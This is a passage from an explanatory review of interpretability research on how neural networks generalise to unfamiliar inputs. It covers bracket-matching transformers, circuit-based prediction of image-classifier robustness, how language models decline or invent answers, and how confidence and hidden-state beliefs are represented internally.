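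The data the researchers used for the compression may be another cause, and it probably matters for depth. They chose the directions using strings no more than ten deep, so they would have dropped any direction the network needs only at greater depths. At depths 11 and 12, a copy with eight dimensions often failed where the original succeeded.

The choice of data is a poor explanation for the failure on new patterns, however. There are so many possible patterns that a fresh sample from the training source consists almost entirely of new ones, and Friedman and colleagues report nearly identical results on such a sample and on long strings with new patterns. The failure was therefore in-distribution. The copy did well on short strings that shared a pattern with a training string, but badly on typical strings. The warning therefore also covers ordinary inputs, where an explanation can fail if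 researchers check it only on easy ones.

A third simplification had the opposite fault of overestimating how well the original model generalises. The original head spreads its attention over several brackets, and Friedman and colleagues gave all of it to the bracket with the highest score. This "one-hot" copy needed no data to construct. It matched the original on every test except strings nested more deeply than those in training, where the original got about 75 per cent right and the copy did slightly better. Checking the copy on new patterns would therefore not have exposed the problem. At great depths, the original can give the right bracket more attention than any other and still answer wrongly. For example, if the correct `(` gets 0.4 of the attention and three `[` brackets get 0.2 each, the copy picks `(`, but the original's mixture contains more `[` than `(`.

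Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in four-layer networks that predict the next character of a Java function. When they compressed one attention head at a time, the copies matched the originals better on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the function. When they compressed one head that behaved like an induction head to 16 dimensions, the copy agreed with the original 75 per cent of the time on such words in Java and as little as 61 per cent in another language. Deeper nesting in Java caused no visible gap, perhaps because real code offers other clues about which bracket comes next.

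The networks were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. But the method they tested is very common. The circles in modular addition also came from keeping a few directions and discarding the rest, which was safe because a computer could check the result on every possible input.

### Two rules that agree on all the training data

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, asked whether someone who has watched a network only on familiar inputs can tell which rule it will follow on new ones. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of round brackets. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j. For a string of n brackets, two rules fit the training data:

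- The counting rule accepts the string if o(n) = c(n).
- The nesting rule accepts it if o(n) = c(n) and also o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j.

Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. The rules disagree on `())(()`, which the counting rule accepts because it has three brackets of each kind. The nesting rule rejects it because the third bracket has no opening bracket to match, which takes o(j) − c(j) to −1. The OOD test used 1,000 strings like this one. A network that followed the nesting rule perfectly would reject them all, and one that followed the counting rule would accept them all.

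Li and colleagues varied the number of layers (one, two or three), the number of attention heads per layer (two or four) and the strength of weight decay (three values). For each combination, they trained 15 networks that differed only in starting weights and the order of the training data. All 270 networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on held-out strings from the training source. On the OOD strings, they formed three clusters. Two corresponded to the counting and nesting rules, and the third to an unexpected rule that depends only on the first bracket.

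| Layers | Networks | Rejected no OOD strings | Rejected at least 90% | Used only the first bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 | 18 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 | 0 |

The counts are less clear-cut than Li and colleagues suggest when they take the clusters as evidence that a network either follows a rule or doesn't. More than half of the networks are in none of the last three columns, although some of these accepted almost everything. Only three networks in total rejected every OOD string.

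One-layer networks never learned nesting, two-layer networks tended to learn it, and three-layer networks varied widely. Weight decay pushed one-layer and three-layer networks towards counting but two-layer networks towards nesting. If weight decay favours the rule a network can implement with the smallest weights, then that rule depends on the architecture and cannot be identified from the rules alone. Chance also mattered. In the most extreme cases, changing only the starting weights or only the order of the data moved the rejection rate by more than 90 percentage points.

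### A leftover rule

The first-bracket rule accepts any string that begins with `(`. It works as follows on five strings:

| String | Source | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First-bracket rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | training | accept | accept | accept |
| `()))` | training | reject | reject | accept |
| `))()` | training | reject | reject | reject |
| `())(()` | OOD | accept | reject | accept |
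| `)(()` | OOD | accept | reject | reject |

On strings from the training source, this rule would classify all the acceptable strings and half of the others correctly, giving 75 per cent accuracy. The 18 networks scored at least 99 per cent on those strings, so they cannot have been using it. On the out-of-distribution strings, the networks made nearly identical judgments and rejected about 55 per cent, the share that begin with `)`.

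Li and colleagues suggest that the rule comes from a leftover circuit. Early in training, the first bracket is a useful clue that a network can quickly learn to use. The network later learns a better rule and suppresses the old one on strings like those in training, but no training example makes it do so on other strings. Many one-layer networks that ended up counting seemed to use the first bracket earlier in training. Weight decay appears to remove the leftover circuit. The first-bracket rule survived in 18 of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay and in none of the 60 trained with it. This resembles the cleanup phase in modular addition, when weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution.

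The evidence for a leftover circuit is still indirect, because the researchers inferred it from behaviour at five saved points in each run and did not locate it inside a network. Whether or not the circuit exists, more testing on strings from the training source would not have exposed the rule.

### Attention that gives the rule away

To predict which rule a network would use, Li and colleagues looked at its attention on familiar strings. The network classifies each string at a marker after the last bracket, so they recorded each head's attention from that marker to every position. They looked for heads that separate violations, the positions where more brackets have closed than opened, from the rest. A head qualified if, on at least 80 per cent of the strings containing both kinds of position, every position of one kind received more attention than every position of the other.

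Nearly all such heads were either violation-detecting heads, which always favour violations, or sign-matching heads, which favour violations if the string ends on one and non-violations otherwise. In `()))`, the running values are 1, 0, −1 and −2, so the string ends on a violation and a sign-matching head favours positions 3 and 4. In `())(()`, only position 3 is a violation and the string does not end on it, so a sign-matching head favours the other five positions.

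These heads have an intuitive connection with nesting, because following the nesting rule requires tracking violations. Among the two-layer and three-layer networks with at least one such head on familiar strings, 96 per cent rejected most of the OOD strings. Of all the networks that rejected most of these strings, 68 per cent had such a head. The rest followed the nesting rule, at least roughly, without a head the researchers could recognise.

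A tougher comparison is with what someone could predict without looking inside. Li and colleagues tested three predictors on networks they had held out, and measured how well each one picked out those in the nesting cluster. The scores are AUC-ROC, so 0.5 is guessing:

| Predictor | Held-out networks with familiar training settings | Held-out networks with unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
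| Has a head that tracks violations | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When a network's combination of depth and weight decay had appeared in the predictor's training data, those settings were more useful for prediction than the network's internals. The first column is also an easy test, because a third of the 270 networks had one layer, and those had neither the heads nor the nesting rule. When the combination was new, the settings were almost useless, but the heads still helped with prediction.

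A standard machine-learning classifier trained on attention statistics unrelated to nesting, such as the largest attention weight and the average position a head attends to, predicted behaviour on unseen inputs slightly better than the heads that the researchers had interpreted. This result counts somewhat against the hope that understanding improves prediction. One advantage of the interpreted heads is that a person can state in advance why they should matter.

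### Heads that work against the rule they predict

Li and colleagues then tested whether the heads cause the behaviour. They ablated attention by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. This lowered the share of OOD strings rejected in networks with violation-detecting heads, as expected if those heads help implement nesting, but raised it in networks with sign-matching heads. Ablating heads one at a time gave the same pattern, as did replacing each head's attention with its average. The presence of sign-matching heads therefore indicates that a network follows the nesting rule, even though the heads make it follow the rule less well. The researchers suggest that the heads are either a side effect of learning to nest or a mechanism that malfunctions on new strings.

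This result depends on how the researchers classify the heads. About a quarter of the heads that are sign-matching on familiar strings favour violations on OOD strings, and the reversal appears when the researchers classify heads by their behaviour on OOD strings. Someone making a prediction would know only how the heads behave on familiar strings. When the researchers classified heads by that behaviour, ablating either type tended to reduce rejections, so the heads used for prediction supported the rule more often than the headline result suggests.

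The ablations also showed that a causal test on familiar data can reveal little about new data. Making all the attention uniform reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, but often had large effects on OOD strings. The two effects had a correlation of only 0.24 across networks. A researcher who tested only familiar strings might have concluded that attention patterns hardly mattered. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate for the loss on familiar strings but are unreliable elsewhere.

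They repeated the study with 79 six-layer language models that turn English statements into questions. In training, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary, because the two are always the same word in training. The two differ in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where a model that moves the first auxiliary would begin the question with "Doesn't".

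Here the head used for prediction attends to the main auxiliary just before the model writes the question. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76 per cent mostly chose the main auxiliary on the new sentences. The paper's figures imply that about two thirds of all 79 models did so, which makes the head a fairly weak predictor. It is also harder to interpret than the bracket heads, because the main auxiliary is always the first one in familiar sentences, so a head that attends to it could serve either rule. Ablating these heads changed the models' choices by less than one percentage point on average. Li and colleagues therefore describe the reversal in the bracket networks as proof that such cases exist, and do not claim that it is typical.

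### Comparing circuits across kinds of image

In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) made predictions about image classifiers. Their main dataset, PACS, contains seven classes, including dogs, horses and guitars, in four styles: photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. A classifier trains on three styles and is tested on the fourth. The researchers reasoned that a classifier is more likely to recognise a sketched dog if it uses the same circuit to recognise dogs in photographs, paintings and cartoons.

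To find the circuits, they added small trainable modules to a pretrained network and left its other weights fixed. They ablated units one at a time on images of one class and measured how far the score for that class fell. They kept the 30 most influential units in each module and linked two units if ablating one changed the activity of the other. This gave one graph for each class in each style. They then scored the similarity of two graphs from 0 to 1 with a graph kernel, a function that compares graphs by the small patterns they share.

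Let S(i, j) be the similarity between the circuit for class i in one style and the circuit for class j in another. With c classes, the Circuit Alignment Score is

CAS = (1/c) × [sum of S(i, i) over all classes] − (1/(c(c − 1))) × [sum of S(i, j) over all pairs with i ≠ j].

The score is higher when each class keeps its circuit as the style changes, and lower when different classes have similar circuits. Suppose there are two classes, and the dog circuits have a similarity of 0.8 across styles, the guitar circuits 0.7, and the two mixed pairs 0.3 and 0.2. The score is the same-class average minus the mixed-pair average, or 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If the dog circuit changed so much between styles that its similarity fell to 0.4, the score would drop to 0.3.

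Banerjee and colleagues calculated the score for 48 classifiers, which combined four architectures, four training methods and three forms of regularisation. They ranked the classifiers by their average score over pairs of training styles and compared this with their ranking by accuracy on the fourth style. The rank correlation was 0.88, where 1 would mean an identical order. The best of three standard measures that compare activations instead of circuits reached 0.58. On two larger datasets, the score's correlations were 0.82 and 0.79.

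The most useful baseline is accuracy on held-out images in the training styles, which developers normally measure anyway. This baseline scored 0.73 on PACS. Circuits beat it by 0.15, half their margin over the activation measures. Circuits from different styles differed by about 0.50 on average, compared with about 0.10 for circuits extracted from separate samples of the same style, so the differences between styles were more than measurement noise.

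The paper describes the score as a prediction from a model's weights alone. Its main attraction is that it needs no images in the new style, but finding the circuits requires labelled images of every class, in several styles. With only one style, there is no change between styles to measure, and the correlation fell to between 0.39 and 0.52 across the datasets and kernels tested. *Inside-Out* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents rival measures for vision transformers, a family of image models, for use when unlabelled images from the new setting are available. In Banerjee and colleagues' comparison on PACS, these reached correlations of 0.89 and 0.98, against 0.91 for CAS on vision transformers. The measure that reached 0.98 needed validation data from out-of-distribution conditions for calibration.

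The choice of how many units to keep raises another doubt. Of the values tried on PACS, 30 units gave the highest correlation, but the best number was 60 on one of the larger datasets and 164 on the other. Finding the best number requires labelled results from the new style, which the method is supposed to do without. Banerjee and colleagues give an independent reason for their choices, which is that these are roughly the smallest circuits that preserve most of the classifier's accuracy. The result is also fairly robust, since the correlation on PACS stayed at 0.83 or above with 16 to 164 units.

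Banerjee and colleagues' mathematical guarantee covers the ranking of classifiers by circuit score, not by accuracy. Suppose two classifiers' true scores, averaged over all possible styles, differ by m, and that difference varies between styles with standard deviation σ. After sampling M styles, the chance of ranking the two scores in the wrong order is at most σ²/(Mm²). With m and σ both equal to 0.1 and three styles, the bound is one third. Extending the guarantee to accuracy requires assuming that a classifier with higher OOD accuracy always has a higher true score. They tested this assumption but did not prove it, so the 0.88 is their evidence for the link.

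They did prove a related result for classifiers with perfect OOD accuracy, but even that proof requires that some images in each class could belong to either of two styles, which is hard to accept for photographs and sketches.

Training settings may also explain part of the correlation, as they did for the bracket networks. Scores and accuracy were both low for classifiers trained in the ordinary way, and both high for those trained with a method that encourages reliance on the same cues in every style. The correlation remained around 0.9 among classifiers with the same training method, and among those with the same architecture, but other settings still varied within each group. None of the rival predictors used the settings alone, so it is unclear how much the circuits add to a prediction based on the settings.

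### Whether prediction needs the right cause

Li and colleagues argue that an internal pattern can be useful to know about even if it doesn't cause the behaviour it predicts. They cite genetic studies that link red hair to painkiller tolerance. A doctor could use that link without believing that hair colour affects the drug. Their own results partly support the argument, because the telltale heads in the question-forming models had some predictive value even though ablating them made almost no difference to behaviour.

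A successful causal test does not guarantee good predictions either. Friedman and colleagues replaced a head's keys and queries with versions compressed to four dimensions. This intervention barely changed the network's answers on easy strings, which would normally support an explanation based on those dimensions, but the explanation failed on harder strings. The correlation of 0.24 between ablation effects is another reason for caution.

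*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* argues that explanations built from features and circuits are often poor at giving useful warnings of failure in deployment, and proposes measurements of the whole system instead, similar to biomarkers in medicine. *Finding Fingerprints of Out-Of-Distribution Failures from In-Distribution Geometry* takes a similar approach to image classifiers that face new classes, looking for signs of failure in how the network represents its training images. The five attention statistics in the bracket study are simple measures of this kind, and they predicted as well as the interpreted heads did.

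The main drawback of relying on correlations is that researchers first have to establish them across many networks. Li and colleagues had 270 networks whose behaviour on the new strings they could look up, and Banerjee and colleagues had 48. A company with one large model has no comparable population, and a correlation found in small networks may not hold for it. Predictions from the bracket heads were less accurate even for networks of the same general type with unfamiliar settings. A causal account can be useful with a single model, as the "@@" prediction was.

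Internal features that play a causal role in a model's behaviour may also be better predictors of it. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, who predicted a language model's errors in simulated out-of-distribution conditions. Features with a causal role on familiar data predicted these errors better than features without one.

The correlational studies also predicted only coarse outcomes, such as which of two known rules a network would follow or which classifier would rank higher. The heads did not reveal the first-bracket rule. Li and colleagues discovered it by looking at the networks' answers to the new strings, a step that prediction is meant to make unnecessary.

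Knowing whether a component causes a behaviour matters most to someone who wants to change the network. A developer who noticed that sign-matching heads correlate with nesting might try to strengthen them, but the ablations suggest that the network would then probably accept more incorrectly nested strings, such as `())(()`.

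## What happens inside a network that does not know the answer

A classifier trained only on cats and dogs has no output for "neither", so it will label a photograph of an aeroplane as one or the other. Its internal activity may still differ between the aeroplane and a photograph of a cat, and a user who could see that difference would know the label was a guess. Researchers looked for such differences first in image classifiers and then in language models, which can also output "I don't know" or a confidence estimate.

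### Missing features in image classifiers

The last layer of an image classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, by multiplying each active feature by a weight for that class and adding up the results. If an object belongs to a class that was not in the training data, its highest logit tends to be low. Dietterich and Guyer (2022) argued in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that this happens because familiar features are missing, not because the network detects anything new. For example, a cat-and-dog classifier may have features for fur, whiskers and floppy ears, and an aeroplane will activate few of them. The classifier has no feature for wings because nothing in its training required one.

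Researchers trained a network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Images from those six classes strongly activated about ten features on average, compared with about six features for images from the other four classes. In another set of pictures, they blurred the main object to find out which features depended on it. They then examined the picture from an untrained class with the lowest top logit, which is the network's score for the class it chose. Features that normally respond to the object and support the chosen class accounted for 6.2 points of the drop in that logit, and the other object-related features accounted for about 1.3.

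The hypothesis also predicts that a classifier will mistake a known object for a new one if something hides the object's familiar features. Blurring had this effect, and the AUC-ROC for separating known objects from new ones fell from 0.67 to 0.54. Dietterich and Guyer also expected classifiers to miss a new object next to a familiar one, because the familiar one would keep the top logit high. As a parallel, they cite a 1970 experiment in which kittens raised among only vertical or only horizontal lines later seemed almost blind to lines of the other orientation.

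### Drift towards a constant guess

Missing features explain why the scores are low, but not what the network outputs instead. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs become less like the training data, outputs often drift towards the best constant guess, the single answer that would score best if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier trained on photographs of which 70 per cent show cats and the rest dogs, that guess is "70 per cent cat, 30 per cent dog". They saw the drift on eight datasets, with shifts that included added noise and a change from photographs to sketches. A general weakening of the output would not explain all of it, because some networks predicted a number together with a margin of error, and the margin grew as the inputs became less familiar.

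In their explanation, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a bias, a number for each unit that does not depend on the input. After training, the weights respond strongly only to the few directions that training images use. The activity from an unfamiliar image lies partly outside those directions, so it shrinks from layer to layer until the biases largely determine the output. When the researchers set the activity at a late layer to zero, leaving only the biases, the output was close to the best constant guess. This fits the familiarity hypothesis, since an image with few familiar features also produces weaker activity.

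The constant guess depends on what the network learns to predict. In one test, a network predicted the reward for each response to a CIFAR-10 image. A correct label earned 1 point, a wrong label lost 4, and declining to answer scored 0. Guessing among the ten classes earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 points on average, so the best constant guess is to decline. This network declined more often as images became noisier. An ordinary classifier almost never did, because declining is never the correct label for a training image.

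Kang and colleagues reported exceptions to the drift towards a constant guess, such as adversarial inputs, which are altered deliberately to fool a network. They could not say exactly when the drift would occur. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes it as typical of networks with high-dimensional inputs, where normalisation keeps activity within bounds and the outputs are often probabilities. Other networks continue in a straight line beyond their training data. If such a network has learned to double numbers between 0 and 10, but with a small error in the slope, the error in its output will grow without limit as the inputs get larger. The paper argues that a constant guess can be more dangerous than a runaway output, because a plausible number arouses less suspicion.

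An unfamiliar object can produce activity much like that of a familiar one. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, because training had never required the network to tell the two apart. A standard measure of distance from the training features separated dogs from the known classes with an AUC-ROC of only 0.54. The researchers also trained a linear classifier on the features of larger networks, using labelled examples of both known and new objects. Even this classifier could not fully separate the two on the harder datasets, so the features lacked some of the necessary information.

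The opposite error can occur when a photograph contains several objects and the classifier is unsure which label to give, although such photographs were common in its training data. Uncertainty scores separated these photographs from photographs of new classes with an AUC-ROC of only about 0.6. The familiarity hypothesis still explains why low scores often indicate a new object, but weak familiar features are neither necessary nor sufficient for an object to be new.

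### Blind guesses by language models

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that a fine-tuned language model's guesses come mainly from the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and counted a question as unfamiliar if the model had done badly on it before fine-tuning. When the target answers to unfamiliar multiple-choice questions were half B and half C, the model's answers to new unfamiliar questions drifted towards the same split. Its answers to familiar questions still favoured the correct letter.

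They then trained two models on trivia, with the same number of questions labelled "I don't know" in each model's data. One model had these labels on unfamiliar questions, and it gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. The other had them on random questions, and its rate of "I don't know" did not vary with familiarity. Something inside the first model must have differed between familiar and unfamiliar questions for fine-tuning to link the answer to unfamiliarity, but this study did not look for it.

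Whether a model admits ignorance or invents an answer can depend entirely on its training rewards. In another test, a correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a blind guess among four options scored 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75 on average. The model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions when declining also lost 3 points, because guessing was then the better policy, and increasingly declined when declining scored 0. A fluent invented answer is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks any internal sign of not knowing.

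### Declining by default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku responds when it does not know the answer, using attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one output. Given only the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "pickleball". This is a reasonable guess for a system that learned to continue text, since the name of a sport normally comes next. When a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, the model replied with an apology and wrote that it could find no record of a sports figure with that name.

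In the chat, features for sports raised the probability of naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features raised the probability of an apology more. The "can't answer" features received input from features that are active in almost any chat with a user, so declining appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened this default. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model said "basketball".

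To test this, the researchers activated the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave responses such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan. The interventions that worked also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, which suggests the circuit is only part of the mechanism.

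The same circuit can explain why a model invents an answer. When the researchers asked Claude for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several known-person and known-answer features were active, though less so than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined to answer. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, none of the known-answer features were active and the model declined without any intervention.

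Karpathy's name was familiar enough that it apparently switched off the model's default of not answering, even though the model could not recall a paper he had written. Once the model had begun to answer, its knowledge that Karpathy worked on deep learning made a famous deep-learning paper a plausible guess. If this account is right, invented answers will be common for people whose names appear often in the training data but whose work appears less often. One case cannot show how common this kind of error is.

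In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando and colleagues had already used sparse autoencoders to find related features in two Gemma 2 models. These features separate known people, places and works from unknown ones. Those that did so best were in the middle layers, as were those that worked across different types of entity. The researchers also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As expected, the features for unknown entities were active more often than those for known ones, although a few of the titles may have appeared in the training data for other reasons.

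The autoencoders were trained on the models before chat fine-tuning, but changing these features also affected whether the chat models declined to answer. Fine-tuning may therefore have connected an existing signal of familiarity to a new response. The later Claude study, a largely independent test with a different model and method, supports the basic finding and proposes how familiarity suppresses the default of declining to answer.

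### Confidence in the next token

Besides declining to answer, a model can become less confident without changing its most likely next token, by spreading its probability more widely. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), Stolfo, Wu and colleagues explained how a small group of neurons, which they call entropy neurons, does this. Entropy is a measure of how widely a distribution is spread.

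An entropy neuron has large output weights but very little direct effect on any token's score, because it adds to the residual stream mostly in directions that the final conversion to token scores discards. Just before that conversion, the model normalises the stream by dividing it by a measure of its overall size. A large addition in a discarded direction increases that size, so the division shrinks everything else, including the parts that determine the scores.

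Suppose only two tokens are possible and their scores are 4 and 2. The model turns the difference between the scores into probabilities, giving the first token 88 per cent. If an entropy neuron doubles the size of the vector, normalisation halves the scores to 2 and 1, and the first token's probability falls to 73 per cent. That token is still the more likely one, because dividing both scores by the same number does not change their order. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in several models with up to 7 billion parameters, and showed that they help regulate confidence when a model continues a repeated sequence.

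The study also identified token frequency neurons, which move the output towards or away from the overall frequency of each token in ordinary text. Those frequencies are the best constant guess for a model that predicts the next token without context, so a push towards them resembles the drift in image classifiers. Unlike entropy neurons, token frequency neurons can change which token is ranked most likely. Neither kind of neuron explains how a model determines that it should be less confident.

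### When a model forms its stated confidence

Many applications ask a model how confident it is. The model could work out its confidence when asked, or it could retrieve a judgement it formed while answering. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities, mainly on Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions. Their prompt contained the question, the model's own answer and a request to rate its confidence, in that order. A transformer processes each token using only that token and the ones before it, so any judgement present at the line break just after the answer must have formed before the request.

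Researchers calculated the difference between the model's activity on high-confidence and low-confidence answers. Adding this difference at the line break raised the later rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating, with the strongest effect in layers 21 to 25. The same change at the colon just before the rating worked best in layers 30 to 35. It had no such effect at the token right after the line break. One would expect this pattern if the model stores a judgement at the line break and later copies it to the place where it writes the rating.

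The line break might instead hold the content of the answer, which the model later uses to work out its confidence. To test this, the researchers swapped the activity there between questions. Replacing a high-confidence answer's activity with a low-confidence answer's lowered the model's confidence rating, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between answers with similar confidence changed the rating much less, although their content differed just as much. Blocking attention gave further evidence that the model does not work out its rating from scratch at the end by looking back at the question and answer.

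The stored judgement also contains information beyond the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer. A probe on the stored activity explained much of the variation in ratings that those probabilities left unexplained. Changing the activity just before the answer began had no effect on the rating, which suggests that the judgement depends on the finished answer. But when the researchers disrupted the answer and restored only the activity at the line break, they recovered only part of the original rating, so information may also reach the rating by other routes. The ratings had an AUC-ROC of 0.71 for separating right answers from wrong ones, which is useful but leaves many errors.

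### Why stated confidence is too high

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the cause of inflated confidence ratings in two models with about 3 billion parameters each. Each model answered a question, then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, the researchers repeated the rating step with the correct answer in its place. To trace the circuit behind the inflated ratings, they used only cases where the model favoured a high rating much more strongly for its own wrong answer than for the correct one.

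The circuit consists mostly of MLPs and a few attention heads in the middle and later layers. Keeping only 3,000 of more than half a million connections reproduced over 70 per cent of the effect, and removing those 3,000 eliminated 74 to 79 per cent of the preference for high ratings. Within each model, mostly the same components ranked highest on three different sets of questions.

Changing these components greatly improved calibration. The researchers measured this with expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. They also used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both. They either replaced each component's activity with an average or steered it, at several strengths. These are some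 of the results on PopQA, a set of factual questions:

| Model | Change to the top ten components | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | none | 0.492 | 0.430 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | steering at strength 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.130 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | none | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | replaced with averages | 0.018 | 0.161 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | steering at strength 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |

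A model can be perfectly calibrated and still give every answer the same confidence rating. If it is right 20 per cent of the time and always states 20 per cent, its calibration error is zero and its Brier score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The Llama figures with averaged components look much like this, though how closely depends on how often the model was right. Steering gave a better Brier score but a worse calibration error. Since the answers were the same in both cases, the steered ratings must have been better at separating right answers from wrong ones. An intervention chosen only for its calibration error could remove the information that makes a rating useful.

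Different ways of expressing doubt can also depend on the same features to very different degrees. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B short logic puzzles. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box and is known not to be in the white one, so the right answer to "Is it in the blue box?" is that it might be. When the puzzle left the answer open, the model expressed certainty in 14 per cent of cases when replying in words, 27 per cent when it had the option of "I don't know", and 80 per cent when it had to give a score from 1 to 5.

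This model expressed certainty by default, but a small group of uncertainty features could override that. Suppressing 20 of these features cut the rate of correctly uncertain wording from 99 per cent to zero, while suppressing 20 certainty features had no effect on replies that expressed certainty. Strengthening the uncertainty features corrected 32 of 34 errors in wording and 30 of 82 failures to say "I don't know". It corrected only 1 of 241 errors in the numerical scores, where the model already gave almost all its probability to "5". A model that can express uncertainty in words may therefore fail to express it in a numerical score.

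Qwen's default is the reverse of that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declines to answer unless familiarity suppresses that response. The studies differed in both the model and the kind of missing information. Claude lacked a fact that might have been in its training data, while Qwen lacked a premise that was left out of the puzzle, and a circuit that handles one kind may not handle the other.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

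Some uncertainty has a correct value that researchers can calculate. Suppose a machine prints the letters A and B and has two hidden modes. In mode 1 it prints A 80 per cent of the time, and in mode 2 it prints A 30 per cent of the time. Before each letter, it switches mode with a probability of 10 per cent. Someone who knows these rules but cannot see the mode can keep a running estimate of it using Bayes' rule:

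new belief in a mode ∝ (chance of being in that mode after a possible switch) × (chance that the mode prints the observed letter).

The sign ∝ means that the two results must be rescaled to add up to 1. If the observer starts at 50 per cent for each mode, the possible switch makes no difference. After an A, the products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, which rescale to 72.7 and 27.3 per cent. The next steps are:

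| Point in the sequence | Belief in mode 1 | Belief in mode 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| After one A | 72.7% | 27.3% |
| After allowing for a switch | 68.2% | 31.8% |
| If the second letter is A | 85.1% | 14.9% |
| If the second letter is B | 38.0% | 62.0% |

A network that only predicts the next letter would benefit from the same estimate. Before the second letter, the chance of an A is 0.682 × 0.8 + 0.318 × 0.3, or about 64 per cent. In 2024 Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from hidden processes like this one and found that the ideal observer's beliefs were represented in the residual stream. Each belief is a point on a line if there are two modes, or in a triangle if there are three, and for some processes the possible beliefs form a fractal. A single linear map could recover that fractal from the network's activations.

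*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) reports similar patterns in recurrent networks as well as transformers. Networks with random, untrained weights fitted the patterns much less well, so the match came from training. Some of the processes that generated the training data need infinitely many hidden states in an ordinary description, but can be described compactly with the mathematics of quantum theory. The trained networks' activity matched the compact description, even though the networks ran on ordinary computers.

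These sequences were far simpler than language. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (August 2026), Jerpelea hid a known process in ordinary-looking prose. As the language model Gemma 2 2B wrote, Jerpelea steered it along one of eight unrelated feature directions, arranged in a ring. The current direction was the hidden state, which had a 95 per cent chance of staying the same at each token and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the text alone. An ideal observer who knew the ring and Gemma's probabilities under each direction could calculate the correct belief about the hidden state at every token.

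A linear readout of the small transformer's activations explained 49 per cent of the variance in the ideal observer's beliefs. It identified the current hidden state correctly 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent for the ideal observer and 12.5 per cent for random guessing. The observer had a large advantage because it used Gemma's probabilities, which the transformer had no access to.

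Much of this success did not depend on learning the ring. Jerpelea trained another transformer on text in which the hidden state could jump to any of the other seven values. On the same test documents, it reached an R² of 0.41 and identified the state correctly 52 per cent of the time. It had learned how each direction affects the text, but not which states are neighbours. The two transformers performed equally well before the first switch in each document, where knowing the neighbours would not help even an ideal observer. This supports the view that the first transformer combines its earlier belief with new evidence, although a linear readout cannot show that the transformer uses the result.

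Causal evidence from larger models is mixed. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, found that activity in the last attention layer tends to vary along one main direction, and that position along it corresponds to the entropy of the next-token prediction. They gave models labelled examples such as "happy is positive" and calculated how certain an ideal learner would be after each number of examples. The models' activity moved along the direction as they saw more examples. But when the researchers removed the direction from a layer of Pythia-410M, the model's behaviour did not become correspondingly less like an ideal learner's. The direction is a good indicator of uncertainty, but the model seems to hold the same information elsewhere too.

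### Ignorance, familiarity and style

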